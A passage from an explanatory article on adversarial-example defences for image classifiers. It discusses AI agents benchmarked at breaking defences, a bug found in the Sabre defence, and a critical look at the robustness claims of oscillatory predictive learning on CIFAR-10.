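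The scores may partly reflect memorised attacks, because several of the defences already had published attacks that the models may have seen in training. Carlini and colleagues tested how much this could matter by giving the agent the relevant attack paper. The success rate did not rise significantly, which suggests memorised attacks contributed little to the early scores, though a more capable agent might make better use of them. Attacks that don't use gradients can also break some defences, so an agent can succeed without understanding how the defence works. A success against the benchmark's implementation doesn't conclusively break the defence, because the implementation may be simplified or have poorly chosen settings.

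The 2020 study was therefore right that one fixed attack is not enough, but the agents show that a program can design attacks for at least some defences. An agent's failure to find adversarial examples is much weaker evidence than its success, because the defence may be robust or the agent may not have got the code to work.

Sometimes an attacker can break a defence by reading its code closely. In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Nicholas Carlini (2024) examined Sabre, a defence that a leading security conference had accepted. Its evaluation showed signs of gradient masking, which he traced to a bug in the evaluation code. Correcting one line removed all the measured robustness. Sabre's developers then changed the defence, and he broke the new version by changing one more line. An agent given both the paper and the code could look for such errors, whereas a standard attack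 run on the faulty code would be affected by them.

### Oscillatory predictive learning

The same questions apply to a new claim of L2 robustness. In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) report that a method they call oscillatory predictive learning makes a network robust without training on attacked images or cleaning its input.

In an ordinary network, an activation is a single number. Here each neuron is a vector x of length 1 with N entries, so for N = 2 it is a point on a circle. The network updates it repeatedly:

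1. Add the signal y from the image to a weighted sum of the neighbouring neurons.
2. Remove the part of this sum that points along x, since it could only change the length of x.
3. Add a learned rotation Ωx.
4. Add the result to x and rescale x to length 1.

If x is (1, 0), the sum in step 1 is (0.3, 0.4) and the learned rotation is zero, then step 2 leaves (0, 0.4). The neuron moves to (1, 0.4) and then back onto the circle at (0.93, 0.37), a turn of about 22 degrees. The default network has three blocks of three updates each, and the neurons start in random positions. Habibi and colleagues suggest that if an attack disturbs some of the neurons, their neighbours can pull them back.

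The network first learns without labels, by predicting its representation of one altered copy of an image from another. It then trains on labelled CIFAR-10 images with ordinary cross-entropy. Its clean accuracy is 86.81%, and its results under attack are as follows:

| Attack | L2 budget 0.5 | L-infinity budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 82.32% | 79.80% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 82.11% | 76.10% |
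| AutoAttack, version for randomised models | Not run | 76.63% |
| Square Attack | Not run | 81.81% |
| PGD images made on a ResNet-50 | 78.52% | 70.59% |

The PGD attacks on the network itself used five restarts and averaged five random draws per gradient. If the L-infinity score of 76.63% held up, it would beat the best adversarially trained transformer, which scored 74.97%, using a tiny fraction of the computation that such records usually require. Habibi and colleagues estimate that their training used 358 times less computation than that of the WideResNet-94-16, which scored 73.71%.

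The last row of the table is a reason for doubt. The attacker made those images on another network, without gradients from the defended one, yet they lowered accuracy more than direct PGD did under both norms. This is the second of the five warning signs of gradient masking. At the L2 budget of 0.5, at least 3.6% of the test images must have an adversarial example that 100 steps of direct PGD missed. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge the discrepancy for L-infinity and say that stronger adaptive attacks may lower the accuracy further.

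They also take two results as signs that the gradients are informative: accuracy falls as PGD takes more steps, and Square Attack lowered accuracy less than the gradient attacks did. Under L2, however, accuracy fell by only 0.21 points between 10 and 100 steps, which one would also expect if the gradients were of little use. The Square Attack result is weak evidence because, in the random ResNet ensembles, choosing a network at random stopped Square Attack without making the classifier robust.

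Their comparison with other randomised defences has a similar weakness. It lists DiffPure's robust accuracy as 71.29% under the same kind of AutoAttack evaluation, on CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity budget of 8/255. Lee and Kim had already used better gradients to reduce DiffPure's accuracy to about 50% at that budget.

The method is also very sensitive to its settings. With N = 4 instead of 2, clean accuracy rose to 92.06%, but accuracy under the L-infinity AutoAttack evaluation fell to 0.03%. Two training runs with N = 2 and identical listed settings scored 75.85% and 30.13%, which suggests either unstable training or an error in the table. Habibi and colleagues think that two-dimensional neurons are too constrained to follow an adversarial perturbation, while four-dimensional ones have enough freedom to do so. Alternatively, both networks may be vulnerable, but gradient attacks may fail to find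 the two-dimensional network's weaknesses. Testing the two-dimensional network on adversarial images made against the four-dimensional one could help distinguish these explanations.

Under L2, the defence has so far been tested only against PGD and the transferred images. It has not been tested against any version of AutoAttack, a minimum-norm attack, an attack that uses only predicted labels, or an attack designed around the oscillating neurons. Some of these tests would be easier to run on a version without random starting positions. That version scored 76.81% in the L-infinity evaluation, so the apparent robustness doesn't depend on randomness. An evaluator could run the full standard AutoAttack on it at an L2 budget of 0.5, including Square Attack, without noise disrupting the attack's comparisons.
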